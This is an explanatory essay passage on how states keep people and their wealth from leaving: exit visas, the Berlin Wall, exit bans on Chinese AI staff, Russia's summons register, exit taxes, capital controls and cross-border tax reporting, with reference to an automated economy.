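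This works best for services that a provider can withhold from people who do not pay, such as schools. If the woman switches to a government that doesn't contribute to the local flood wall, the wall still protects her while her neighbours pay for it. De Puydt accepted that some matters would have to remain common to everyone in an area.

Disputes between members of different governments raise a similar problem. Suppose a driver hits his neighbour, and his government's law sets much lower damages than hers. De Puydt thought that ordinary courts and the principles neighbouring states already used would be enough to settle such cases. But if the two governments disagree, some court has to be able to bind both of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of freely chosen communities also needs a central body, which residents cannot leave by filling in a form.

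Defence is harder still, because an army can also threaten the people it protects. The government with the strongest army could take over the others or forbid its own members to switch. This danger would grow if machines replaced soldiers, who might refuse to fight their neighbours.

Panarchy could also end redistribution. Suppose 100 adults share an island, and one of them owns machines that earn 10 million a year. A 30% tax on those earnings pays everyone 30,000. If the owner can change governments without moving, she will join one that charges her almost nothing, and the other 99 will have to choose among governments with no money. To prevent this, some common authority would have to tax the machines where they stand and give each resident a sum to take to the government of her choice. Panarchy would then be much like the payments attached to each resident, and residents would again have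 to move to leave the authority that made the payments.

### How many jurisdictions are enough

A resident who wants to escape her government needs only one decent place that is sure to admit her. But the possibility of leaving puts pressure on governments only if they want residents and compete for them. If residents only cost governments money, having a thousand governments instead of two would add no pressure.

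Suppose some arrangement does make residents profitable. Governments might still agree, openly or not, to offer poor services and share the gain. Let there be *n* identical governments, which together make the same surplus every year as long as none of them improves. If one does improve, everybody moves there and it takes the whole surplus until the rest catch up, after which competition wipes the surplus out for all of them. Keeping to the agreement pays when

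*n* ≤ 1 / (1 − *δ*)

where *δ* is what a surplus is worth today if it arrives one response time later. With money discounted at 5% a year and rivals that take a year to catch up, *δ* is 0.95 and as many as 20 governments can collude. If rivals need four years, only five can. If they need a month, the number is over 200.

These numbers are much too neat to be forecasts. People do not all move at once, so a government that breaks the agreement gains less, which makes collusion easier. Governments also want different things, which makes collusion harder. Still, software that let governments quickly watch and match each other's offers would tend to help a cartel.

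A cartel is safer when no new competitors can enter its market. Friedman and Taylor (2020), in *Entry Barriers and Competitive Governance*, observe that most earlier arguments assumed free movement among many jurisdictions was enough to make them compete. If founding a new jurisdiction were easy, even a few existing ones might govern well to discourage newcomers. Próspera's experience suggests that founding one is not yet easy.

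The need for defence sets an upper limit on the number of jurisdictions. Suppose the world produces 100 trillion a year and each jurisdiction can spend 5% of its output on defence. If a credible defence costs 50 billion a year, at most 100 jurisdictions can defend themselves. If it costs 1 trillion, at most five can, which is few enough to collude even when each takes four years to respond to the others. Nobody knows whether automation would raise or lower this cost. Cheap drones might let a small city hold off an invader, or victory might go to whoever had the most computing power.

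Smaller jurisdictions can rely on other countries' forces for protection. Iceland has no army and depends on NATO. Iraq overran Kuwait within days in 1990, and Kuwait needed a coalition led by the United States to restore its government seven months later. Under such protection, people could choose among many small governments, but all of them would depend on whoever commanded the common force, and nobody could escape that commander by moving from one to another.

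## How states stop people from leaving

Even if another country would admit the shopkeeper, her own government may not let her leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, includes the right to leave a country, but states may restrict that right by law where necessary, for example to protect national security or public order. The Soviet Union and East Germany ratified the treaty in 1973 and continued to stop most of their citizens from leaving.

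### Permission to leave

The Soviet Union required its citizens to get an exit visa, a permit from their own government to go abroad, and this stopped most people before they got near the border. Those who wanted to emigrate usually had to claim that they were joining relatives, and they needed an invitation from a relative abroad, a reference from their employer and their parents' consent. Asking for the reference told the employer that they wanted to leave, and many applicants lost their jobs before officials made a decision. The state often refused people because they had once had access to secrets. Those it refused became known as refuseniks, and some waited more than ten years.

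Soviet exit visas were cheap to run because the danger of applying deterred people, but they hurt the country's trade. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose and fell with US–Soviet relations, dropping from about 51,000 people in 1979 to fewer than 1,000 in 1986. Some applicants got round the rules with invitations from invented relatives in Israel, and dancers and athletes defected on foreign tours.

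Cuba required an exit permit until January 2013. It cost about $150, when a typical state salary was around $20 a month, and doctors could wait years for the health ministry to release them. People who couldn't get a permit left by raft or stayed abroad after an official trip. Most Cubans now need only a passport, but the government can still refuse to let people travel if it wants to keep their skills or considers their departure against the public interest. It has often stopped dissidents and journalists this way, and in late 2015 it again made many specialist doctors ask permission.

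For most other Cubans, the main obstacle after 2013 was finding a country that would admit them. After Nicaragua stopped requiring visas for Cubans in November 2021, hundreds of thousands reached the United States within about two years, many by that route.

### The Berlin Wall

Exit permits work only if people can't walk across the border without one. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, and its population fell from about 19 million to 17 million. The government fenced off the border with West Germany in 1952, but anyone who reached East Berlin could still take a train into West Berlin and fly out. Nearly 200,000 people left in 1960, and more than 30,000 in July 1961 alone.

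On 13 August 1961, police and soldiers closed the border around West Berlin with barbed wire, which they soon replaced with concrete. From then until the end of 1988, only about 40,000 people got through the border defences, or roughly 1,500 a year. Some dug tunnels or hid in cars, and others crossed from neighbouring communist countries. At least 140 people died at the Wall.

East Germany had about 47,000 border troops at their peak, roughly one for every 360 people. A wall also holds people whom the government would be happy to lose, so from 1964 East Germany let pensioners visit the West, while most people of working age could not go. If a pensioner never came back, the state no longer had to pay her pension. Better relations with West Germany may have been another reason for the policy, but exempting pensioners suggests that the Wall was mainly there to keep workers in.

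### Punishing the family

Eritrea can't watch every stretch of its desert border, so it also punishes the relatives of people who leave. National service there officially lasts 18 months but often goes on for many years, and few people of service age can get an exit visa. Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that officials were fining families 50,000 nakfa, more than $3,000, for each member who had fled, and jailing relatives who did not pay.

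This costs the state very little and may even bring in money. It can also deter people whom guards would not have caught, if they care about those they would leave behind. Even so, about half a million Eritreans have become refugees, from a country of probably fewer than four million people. Many of them must have thought that staying in national service was worse than the risk to their families.

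### Exit bans in China

An exit ban stops a named person or group from leaving while others can still travel. China has long imposed such bans on debtors and people under investigation. It has also banned people from leaving in order to put pressure on someone else. In 2018, officials stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from going home, apparently to make their father return to face fraud charges. They could not leave until 2021.

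Collecting passports has a similar effect on larger groups. In 2016, police in Xinjiang told residents to hand theirs in. Chinese state-owned companies are known to hold their senior executives' passports, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

New rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), was mostly about safety warnings for travellers and mentioned the bans only as "restrictive measures". A translation of the full text, Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), shows that officials may stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving:

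- People who have served administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or getting travel documents by fraud, for six months to three years.
- People who have endangered national security or interests through illegal acts abroad, for six months to three years after their return.
- People who have broken rules such as those on exporting technology, if this may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The rules set no time limit for these bans.

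When someone is banned from leaving the country, officials must give her written reasons and explain how to appeal. But they need not tell her anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so she might learn of the ban only at passport control.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed the rules for companies and travellers, say that a technology-related exit ban requires an actual violation. Officials may not stop someone merely because of her occupation or employer, and the rules introduce no general requirement to ask permission before travelling. The protection this gives depends on what officials count as a violation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

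Press reports describe a separate, stricter system for people who work on AI. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

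The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this. Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed people, the ministry concerned did not respond to questions, and nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval. The Financial Times has reported that officials barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta. However, China's published rules now allow it to ban people from leaving over technology violations.

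The approval system is hard to reconcile with the principle that a person's job alone is not enough to justify an exit ban. Song and Guan distinguish, for public officials, between an employer's internal approval and a formal ban that border guards enforce. This distinction may explain the conflict if it also applies to AI researchers. A researcher who travelled without approval might then get into trouble at work but not be stopped at the airport.

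A state can stop a few hundred specialists from leaving without closing its border to everyone, but this could drive away their successors. A talented student who expects to need permission to leave later has a reason to emigrate before officials consider her important.

### Russia's call-up register

Russia has automated much of the work of stopping people from leaving. When it called up reservists in 2022, men could avoid the army by going abroad or ignoring the summons. Ignoring it risked a fine of only 3,000 roubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026). Officials had to deliver summonses in person, so many men escaped conscription by living away from their registered address.

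A Russian law signed in April 2023 created a register for electronic summonses. Tax offices, courts, hospitals and universities must supply it with information, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law on electronic summonses and restrictions on dodgers* (2023).

1. A draft office posts a summons in the register.
2. After seven days the summons counts as delivered, whether or not the man has seen it.
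3. He may not leave Russia until he reports to the draft office. The EU's asylum agency, in EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, dates this ban from the day of posting, while other accounts have it start later.
4. If he still has not appeared after 20 days, he can lose the right to drive, take out loans or register property.

Russia began issuing electronic draft summonses in 2025, but border guards still missed some of the men who had received one. The summons register has been running at full scale since March 2026. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave the country contacted Idite Lesom, a group that helps men avoid the army. Border guards had let 50 of them through and stopped 23, according to The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026). These numbers don't show how often the system stops conscripts overall,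 since men who have trouble at the border are probably more likely to contact such a group.

Russia's system of exit bans is hard to plan around. One man checked the register before flying to Yerevan and found no ban. Border guards stopped him anyway, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. A man from Novosibirsk got his draft office to lift his ban, but border guards stopped him again two days later because their records still showed it. Another man crossed the land border into Kazakhstan even though the register listed him as banned.

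Russian conscripts used to avoid Russian border checks by leaving through Belarus. In April 2026, Belarusian officials said they would use a shared database to identify and stop anyone under a Russian travel ban (The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026)). Of 11 conscripts who told Idite Lesom they had tried this route, four got out.

A mistake in the register can also stop someone who has obeyed a summons from leaving. In September 2026, border guards in Krasnodar stopped a 24-year-old reservist because the register said he had ignored a summons in November 2025, though he had gone to the draft office, according to The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026). This is the first known case involving a reservist, and Idite Lesom cautions that it does not show a general ban on reservists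 leaving.

Russia also uses passports to stop men from leaving. In 2023, the lower house of parliament approved a bill that let border guards confiscate the passports of people under a travel ban (The Moscow Times, 2023). In October 2026, the state news agency TASS reported that men of draft age without a military ID could be unable to apply for a passport, though Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is a new rule. Some who leave may face penalties abroad under a law described in JAMnews' *Russia’s state Duma passes law targeting citizens abroad*.

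The register must have been expensive to build, but adding one more name to it costs almost nothing. Russia planned to conscript 261,000 men in 2026, and draft offices can now process them year-round (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia to conscript 120,000 men*, 2026). Checking that many names by hand at every airport would take far more staff.

### Restrictions in democracies

Democracies also stop some people from leaving. A judge can make a defendant hand in her passport until her trial. Under a law Congress passed in 2015, the US State Department can refuse or revoke the passport of someone whose tax debt is above a threshold, which was originally $50,000 and has since risen with inflation. The debtor gets a notice, can go to court, and can keep her passport by agreeing to pay in instalments.

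A Russian under a travel ban can get it lifted by reporting to the draft office, just as an American barred from leaving over a tax debt can by paying it. But the American is then free to leave, while the Russian may end up in the army. The American can also ask a court independent of the tax office to correct a mistake.

Lawful restrictions should also last no longer than necessary. Bulgaria barred a businesswoman from leaving for about nine years over unpaid taxes. In *Riener v. Bulgaria* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may use travel bans to collect tax, but it ruled against Bulgaria because officials had kept renewing the ban almost automatically, without considering whether it was still justified.

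War makes the distinction harder to draw. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. It let those aged 18 to 22 leave again only in August 2025. These men had broken no law. Ukraine is defending itself, and the ban is public and depends on martial law, which parliament has to renew every 90 days. Still, a Ukrainian man covered by the ban has no more choice about leaving than a Russian conscript does.

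### Why governments hold people

Many autocracies let people leave freely. Michael Miller and Margaret Peters studied why in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, published online in 2018. They wanted to separate the ways emigration helps an autocrat, such as by removing critics, from the danger that emigrants would send democratic ideas home.

Miller and Peters used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. From features such as geography and economic conditions, they estimated how many people would be expected to leave each autocracy and where they would go. They used these estimates because actual emigration depends partly on whether the government allows it. Autocracies whose expected emigrants would go disproportionately to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and also restricted emigration more. Autocracies that more people were expected to leave for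 economic reasons tended to survive longer and let people go more freely.

The study's method does not fully isolate the effect of emigration. People in a country close to democracies may also trade with them and watch their television, which could encourage democracy even if nobody emigrated. The autocracies in the data also still needed workers, so the results can't show directly what an automated autocracy would do.

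The net-contribution condition gives a rough idea of how automation would change a government's motives. A government gains by holding someone who wants to leave if

(*T* + *V* − *C*) + *D* > *K*

where the part in brackets is her net contribution, *D* is the harm she could do to the people in power from abroad, and *K* is the cost of stopping her. In the state that taxes wages, her net contribution is 6,000 a year, so holding her pays if it costs less than that, even if she is harmless. In the state that taxes machines, it is −22,000. Holding a harmless resident there would lose money even if stopping her were free.

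Automation would therefore remove the main reason for a wall like Berlin's. Russia's reason for its register would also disappear if machines replaced soldiers. But governments could still have reasons to hold particular people:

- An engineer may know secrets that are worth far more than 22,000 to a rival state. This motive should weaken as her knowledge goes out of date, although Soviet officials refused people over secrets from jobs they had left years before.
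- An owner of machines might take her wealth with her. If the government could tax or keep that wealth when she left, it would have less reason to hold her.
- A relative of someone abroad can be useful as a hostage, as the Liu siblings apparently were, whether or not her work is worth anything.
- A critic may be more dangerous in a country with a free press than at home, where the police can silence her.

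Stopping particular people from leaving has become cheaper. East Germany had to guard its whole border to stop anyone, whereas a modern state can put a few thousand names in a database and let everyone else go. It also does not have to keep paying 22,000 a year to support a critic it wants to hold, because it can stop her basic income and still keep her name on the list.

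## Whether wealth can leave with its owner

A government can let people leave and still keep the money they live on, which hurts them most if they can't earn a wage abroad. Suppose a woman lives on a basic income of 20,000 a year that stops when she moves abroad. At an interest rate of 5%, she would need 400,000 in savings to replace it, so leaving costs her as much as if officials had confiscated 400,000 at the border. Few countries would admit her, because she would arrive destitute.

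People who own assets start in a better position, but governments have several ways to keep some or all of an owner's wealth when the owner leaves.

### How an exit tax works

An exit tax is a tax on a person or firm that gives up residence or citizenship, usually on gains not yet realised. Countries normally tax the rise in a share's value only when the owner sells. Without an exit tax, the owner can move to a country that doesn't tax such gains and sell there.

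Norway has one of the stricter exit taxes, described in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025). Suppose Kari put 1 million kroner into a company, and her shares are worth 21 million when she moves to another European country.

1. Norway treats her as if she had sold the shares the day before her residence ended, which gives a gain of 20 million.
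2. The first 3 million of the gain is free of tax, which leaves 17 million.
3. At the rate of 37.84%, she owes about 6.4 million. (A small deduction for a risk-free return on her investment would reduce this a little.)
4. She can pay in 12 yearly instalments of about 536,000 without interest, or pay everything after 12 years with interest.
5. If there is a real risk that Norway could not collect the money, she has to provide security.

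Because the instalments are interest-free, the 6.4 million costs Kari the equivalent of about 4.75 million today if she can earn 5% elsewhere and makes the first payment after a year. She can also pledge the shares as security, and she does not have to pay early if their value drops, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The National Budget 2025* (2024). If she moves back within 12 years and still owns the shares, Norway cancels the tax.

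Dividends are a bigger problem for her. If the company pays her 1 million, 700,000 of her exit tax falls due immediately. Norway may also withhold 25% of a dividend paid to an owner abroad, though tax treaties typically reduce this to 15%. At the full 25%, she would keep 50,000 before any tax in her new country.

### The American, German and Norwegian rules

| | United States | Germany | Norway |
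|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the tax | Giving up citizenship or long-term permanent residence | Moving abroad | Moving abroad |
| Main assets covered | Most assets worldwide | Stakes of at least 1% in a company, large fund holdings | Shares, share funds and similar assets |
| Gain free of tax | $910,000 | Little or none | 3 million kroner |
| Highest rate | About 24% | About 28% | 37.84% |
| Time to pay | Until sale or death, with interest | Seven yearly instalments, without interest | Up to 12 years |
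| Security | Required | Usually required | Required if there is a real risk of non-payment |

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American who moves to Portugal owes no exit tax unless she also renounces her citizenship. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8854* (2025), the tax applies to anyone who is worth at least $2 million, has recently paid a lot of income tax, or cannot certify that they have met their tax obligations for the past five years. Anyone who defers payment must give up treaty rights that would prevent the IRS from collecting. The amount of gain exempt from the tax rose from $890,000 in 2025 to $910,000 in 2026, according to *US exit tax explained*, a guide from the tax-preparation firm Taxes for Expats.

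Germany used to let people who moved within Europe defer its exit tax indefinitely. A 2022 reform replaced this with payment in instalments, on the same terms for every destination, according to the German parliament's research service. Stenert (2022) lists events that make the whole debt due at once, including selling the shares, missing an instalment or taking out more than a quarter of their value in dividends. Since 2025 the tax has also covered some investment funds. It applies to investors who hold at least 1% of a fund or whose holding cost more than a set amount, according to CMS's *JStG 2024*.

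Exit taxes may collect very little if owners can defer them for long enough. Between 2012 and 2022, Norway assessed about 50 billion kroner in exit tax and received about 50 million, or 0.1%. It cancelled the tax for emigrants who kept their shares for five years. After Norway abolished that rule in November 2022, emigrants could still postpone payment forever while taking their companies' profits as dividends. In 2024, it introduced a 12-year limit on deferral and a dividend rule to prevent this.

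European law limits how quickly a state can collect an exit tax. In a 2016 case against Portugal, the EU's Court of Justice held that emigrants must be able to choose between paying immediately and paying later, though a state may charge interest and ask for security. For companies, the court has accepted instalment periods of five and ten years. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether Norway follows the rules of the European single market, was still reviewing the Norwegian tax in 2026.

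### Whether the gains are owed

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance argues that a person who grows rich in Norway has used its infrastructure, schools and health care. If she can leave without paying tax on her gains, the people who stay have to pay more or accept worse services. An exit tax also makes it harder for other countries to attract Norwegians with special low rates. The ministry is defending its own law, but its main argument is reasonable, because the person leaving would have owed tax on the same gain if she had stayed and sold her assets.

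Norway does not follow the principle consistently. When an immigrant leaves, the exit tax counts only gains since she arrived. But if she sells her shares while living in Norway, she also pays tax on gains from before she came, as Mondaq's *Exit Tax Reform* (2026) explains.

Critics object that owners have to pay an exit tax on gains they have not received. A founder's shares may be worth 21 million on paper while she has hardly any cash, and nobody can be sure what a private company is worth until someone buys it. The law firm Wiersholm (2025), which argued against the Norwegian rules, adds that a temporary resident with foreign shares can owe a large exit tax because the krone has fallen, even if the shares have not risen.

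Norway's Tax Commission, which reported in June 2026, accepted some of these complaints. According to Mondaq, it unanimously recommended exempting people who had lived in Norway for at most seven of the previous ten years, and cutting the share of each dividend that goes towards the tax from 70% to 37.84%. All but three members wanted to keep the 12-year limit if European law allows it. The other three would collect the tax only when the owner sells, because they think the current rules make founders consider leaving before they have started a business. In a motion that Soellner assessed for the Bundestag, Germany's right-wing AfD proposed abolishing the exit tax to make the country more attractive to business.

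An exit tax weakens the threat to leave if it takes more from people who leave than they would owe if they stayed. Norway's sometimes does. If Kari's company fails two years after she moves, she still owes the 6.4 million, but if she had stayed, she would have no gain left to tax. The Commission suggested considering relief for genuine losses within three years. If the tax took only what she would have owed by staying, Kari could still leave to escape whatever the government did next, including raising taxes on future gains.

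### The German flight tax

The flight tax that Germany introduced in December 1931 was much heavier. Heinrich Brüning's government wanted to stop money leaving during a banking crisis, so it charged emigrants 25% of everything they owned if they had more than 200,000 marks or a high income. Only people who left owed the tax, and they owed it even if their assets had never risen in value.

The Nazis kept the tax and used it to rob Jews whom they were driving out of the country. In 1934 they lowered the wealth threshold to 50,000 marks and let tax offices demand security from people they suspected of planning to leave. Revenue rose from about 1 million marks in 1932–33 to more than 340 million in 1938–39.

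Emigrants then had to exchange what was left for foreign currency at a punitive rate, and by September 1939 the state kept 96% of the money exchanged. At that rate, a family with 100,000 marks lost 25,000 to the flight tax and 72,000 in the exchange, and arrived abroad with the equivalent of 3,000, before the other levies on Jewish property. Poverty also made it harder for refugees to get visas. Brüning's decree gave the Nazis a legal basis for the tax and officials who were already enforcing it, though they would probably have robbed emigrants anyway.

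### Capital controls

Governments can also restrict how much money people move across the border or change into foreign currency. Iceland did this in November 2008, after its three largest banks collapsed and its currency fell sharply. Icelanders could still move to most of Europe, but they could not freely take their savings, and they had to show a ticket to buy foreign currency for a trip. The controls probably prevented a further fall in the krona, which would have made imports and foreign debts more expensive for everyone who stayed. The controls were supposed to be temporary, but Iceland did not lift most of them until March 2017.

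Although Cyprus used the euro, it closed its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013, then limited withdrawals to €300 a day and the cash a traveller could take abroad to €1,000. Large depositors at the Bank of Cyprus also had to accept shares in the bank in place of almost half their uninsured money. A euro in a Nicosia bank was no longer as useful as a euro in Frankfurt, because the depositor needed the bank's cooperation to move it. Cyprus removed the last controls in 2015.

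China's limits are permanent. Each citizen can normally buy foreign currency worth $50,000 a year, and may not use it to buy property or shares abroad. A family of four that sold a flat for $1 million would need five years to take the proceeds out within this quota. Emigrants can apply to transfer more, but officials must approve it. Some people get around the quota by illegally using their relatives' allowances.

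### Frozen accounts

Owners may be unable to use their wealth even after moving it abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of this was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia still formally owned the assets, but Euroclear could not lawfully follow its instructions. The block did not affect the gold in Russia's own vaults. An emigrant who moves her savings to a foreign bank is in a similar position, since she now depends on the government that regulates that bank.

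In the same month, Canada froze the domestic accounts of people taking part in a protest against its covid rules. The government invoked the Emergencies Act and did not ask a court before ordering banks to freeze the accounts. Banks froze about 280 accounts and released most within days. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that invoking the act had been unreasonable and that the financial measures had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026.

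The protesters had a remedy that a Russian or Chinese dissident would be unlikely to get, but they won nearly two years after they needed the money. Someone who has to leave in a hurry can't wait for a judgment, and the bank will obey the order until a court cancels it.

### Whether cryptoassets escape

Bitcoin lets people hold wealth without a bank. Anyone who knows the secret key can spend the coins, and an owner can carry the key across a border by memorising a phrase of 12 or 24 words. This helps refugees whose government would search their luggage and freeze their accounts.

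An owner who holds her wealth in cryptocurrency still has to convert it to pay for food and rent. Most people do this through exchanges, which have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts as banks do. During the 2022 trucker protest in Canada, police told exchanges to stop dealing with 34 cryptocurrency wallets. The public record of transactions also helps investigators follow coins between wallets. Many people hold stablecoins, which track the dollar, but their issuers can block particular coins.

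Countries' exit taxes differ in whether they cover cryptoassets. The American tax covers most property, including bitcoin. The Norwegian ministry's list covers shares and claims based on them, which seems to leave out bitcoin held directly. Even where the tax applies, an owner can try to hide her coins, although tax authorities increasingly share data on accounts. For most people in an automated economy, the harder problem would be having anything to put into bitcoin, for example if they spend all of their basic income.

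### AI assets

Much of the wealth in an automated economy would be in data centres, power stations and land, which stay where they are when their owner leaves. She could copy a trained AI model to another country within hours, but she would still need a data centre there to run it. Chips are easier to ship than buildings, and because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years, she could also move her computing capacity by installing the replacements abroad.

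Shares are the most portable form of this wealth because they can be transferred to a new owner or a foreign account while the machines stay in place. Their value still depends on the government where the machines are located.

Export controls can also make it harder for owners to take their wealth with them. The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, so an owner who emigrates there would need one to ship her hardware. Controls can also cover knowledge. Under American rules, showing restricted technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if both people are in California. In 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in whether TikTok's Chinese owner could sell the app's American business.

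A country can also restrict who owns a firm. American law lets foreigners hold no more than a quarter of the voting shares in an airline. If a government applied a similar rule to AI companies, a founder who renounced her citizenship might have to sell most of her shares.

### What a leaver would keep

Most people will never own a data centre, so what they could take abroad would depend on how the state shared out the income from machines. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. They consider what happens when a company relocates, but the differences between the proposals also matter for citizens who move abroad.

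Under a basic income, the state taxes companies and pays people cash. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, which it keeps receiving if the company moves. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-producing assets of her own, so she receives the dividends without relying on the state to pass them on.

Suppose each scheme provides a resident with 20,000 a year. As in the state that taxes machines, the resident pays 3,000 of this back in tax on purchases and uses services costing 5,000.

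| Scheme | Income a leaver keeps | What the state saves when she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income for residents | 0 | 22,000 |
| Sovereign wealth fund that pays residents | 0 | 22,000 |
| Sovereign wealth fund that pays citizens anywhere | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Universal basic capital | 20,000, before tax on dividends | 2,000 |

Portable income gives her somewhere to go. The state also has much less to gain by driving her out, because it would have to keep paying her after she left. If it raised the tax on purchases above 25%, it would collect more from her than the 5,000 it spends on her services, so it would lose money if she left.

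Existing public funds usually stop benefiting people who move away. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and people who leave permanently lose it. Norway mostly spends its fund's returns on public services, which residents cannot take abroad. Payments that continue abroad can still lose value. Britain pays its state pension to people who retire to Australia but raises it with prices or wages only for pensioners at home, not for them.

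Basic capital is more secure because the citizen legally owns it, but Trammell and Ho note that a government might restrict sales to stop people from squandering their shares. An emigrant could then live on the dividends but couldn't sell shares to buy a house or meet another country's wealth requirement. An exit tax could also take much of her capital. If the state gave her the shares for free and they are now worth 400,000, all 400,000 counts as a gain. At Norway's rate, with no allowance, she would owe about 151,000. If she sold shares to pay the tax and the rest earned 5%, her annual income from them would fall from 20,000 to about 12,400.

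Even without an exit tax, her old government can reach the machines that earn her dividends. It could raise the tax on dividends paid abroad from 25% to 60%, cutting her income from 15,000 to 8,000, or seize the data centre. She may have lost her vote by then, and voters who stayed would benefit from the money.

Trammell and Ho describe a more extreme scheme in which each citizen also gets a device that can switch off or destroy some of the machines. If the device worked from abroad, an emigrant could still threaten the government with the loss of those machines' output. They acknowledge that such devices could be immensely dangerous if badly designed. A government that controlled the building could also disconnect an emigrant's device after she left.

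Spreading the shares across countries would protect her better. If a tenth of her income came from machines in each of ten countries, her old government could take at most 2,000 of the 20,000. The other nine governments could tax foreign shareholders too, but they would have no particular reason to punish her for leaving.

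## How states cooperate to make leaving less useful

Other governments may have no reason of their own to punish an emigrant, but they can agree to help the government she left. Such agreements are hard to keep because each government also gains by attracting the others' taxpayers.

### Why governments undercut each other

Suppose Norland and Westmark each have a million adults, and the machines in each state earn their owners 100 billion a year. If one state taxes this income at 40% and the other at 30%, owners move 70% of the income in the higher-tax state to the lower-tax one.

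| Revenue per year | Westmark taxes at 40% | Westmark taxes at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Norland taxes at 40% | 40 billion each | Norland 12 billion, Westmark 51 billion |
| Norland taxes at 30% | Norland 51 billion, Westmark 12 billion | 30 billion each |

Norland and Westmark each raise more revenue at 30% than at 40%, whatever the other does. But if both charge 30%, each raises 10 billion a year less than if they had agreed to charge 40%.

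The two states may keep such an agreement if they can monitor each other. A state that secretly undercuts the other gains 11 billion a year until the other finds out and does the same, then loses 10 billion a year. At a 5% discount rate, cheating pays only if it stays secret for more than about 13 years. Governments can't hide their official tax rates, but tax havens hid foreigners' bank accounts for much longer than 13 years. Politicians who expect to lose office soon may also cheat regardless of the later losses.

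Small states are harder to bring into the agreement. A haven whose residents earn 1 billion raises 0.4 billion by taxing them at 40%. If it instead charges 5% and attracts 50 billion of income from elsewhere, it raises about 2.6 billion. It would lose revenue by joining, so the other states have to pay or threaten it. Threats work best when they come from a government that controls access to a market banks and companies can't do without.

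### Reports on bank accounts

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies made tax havens promise to answer questions about particular account holders. This achieved little, because a tax office had to suspect someone before it could ask. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, including dividends and interest. Almost all banks agreed to report.

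More than 100 jurisdictions, including all the large offshore centres, have since adopted a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard. The United States has not joined it. For a Dane with an account in Singapore, it works as follows:

1. The bank establishes that she is resident in Denmark. If a shell company holds the account, the bank has to identify the people behind it.
2. The bank reports her balance, interest, dividends and sales to Singapore's tax authority.
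3. Once a year, Singapore sends this information to Denmark.
4. The Danish tax authority can compare it with her tax return.

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 such reports a year with Danish tax records and bank transfers. Of every 100 kroner that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad, owners brought home about 40 and began to declare another 20. The tax authority could now see a further 10, which it could tax by auditing more people. The other 30 stayed hidden. The study's main result, a 70% fall in the tax lost offshore, therefore includes some money that Denmark has yet to collect.

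Estimates for the whole world are rougher. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) tentatively concluded that offshore evasion had fallen to about a third of its earlier level. But *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello) reports that havens disclose about 40% less wealth than researchers think they hold. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues) estimates that the system captures between 38% and 93%, depending on the country. Denmark also has an unusually capable tax authority. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* (Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation) reports that no low-income country takes part, and that one obstacle is that a country generally has to send data to receive it.

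Owners can also switch to assets that banks do not report. Zucman's *Globalisation, taxation and inequality* describes a study that found 227 residents of Norway who owned property in Dubai, only 66 of whom had declared it for Norway's wealth tax. Cryptoassets are another gap, which the OECD is trying to close with its Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Exchanges and brokers in the EU, Britain and some other places began collecting customer data in January 2026, and tax authorities are due to start exchanging it in 2027. The framework covers transfers between an exchange and a customer's private wallet, but nobody reports what the customer does with the coins after that.

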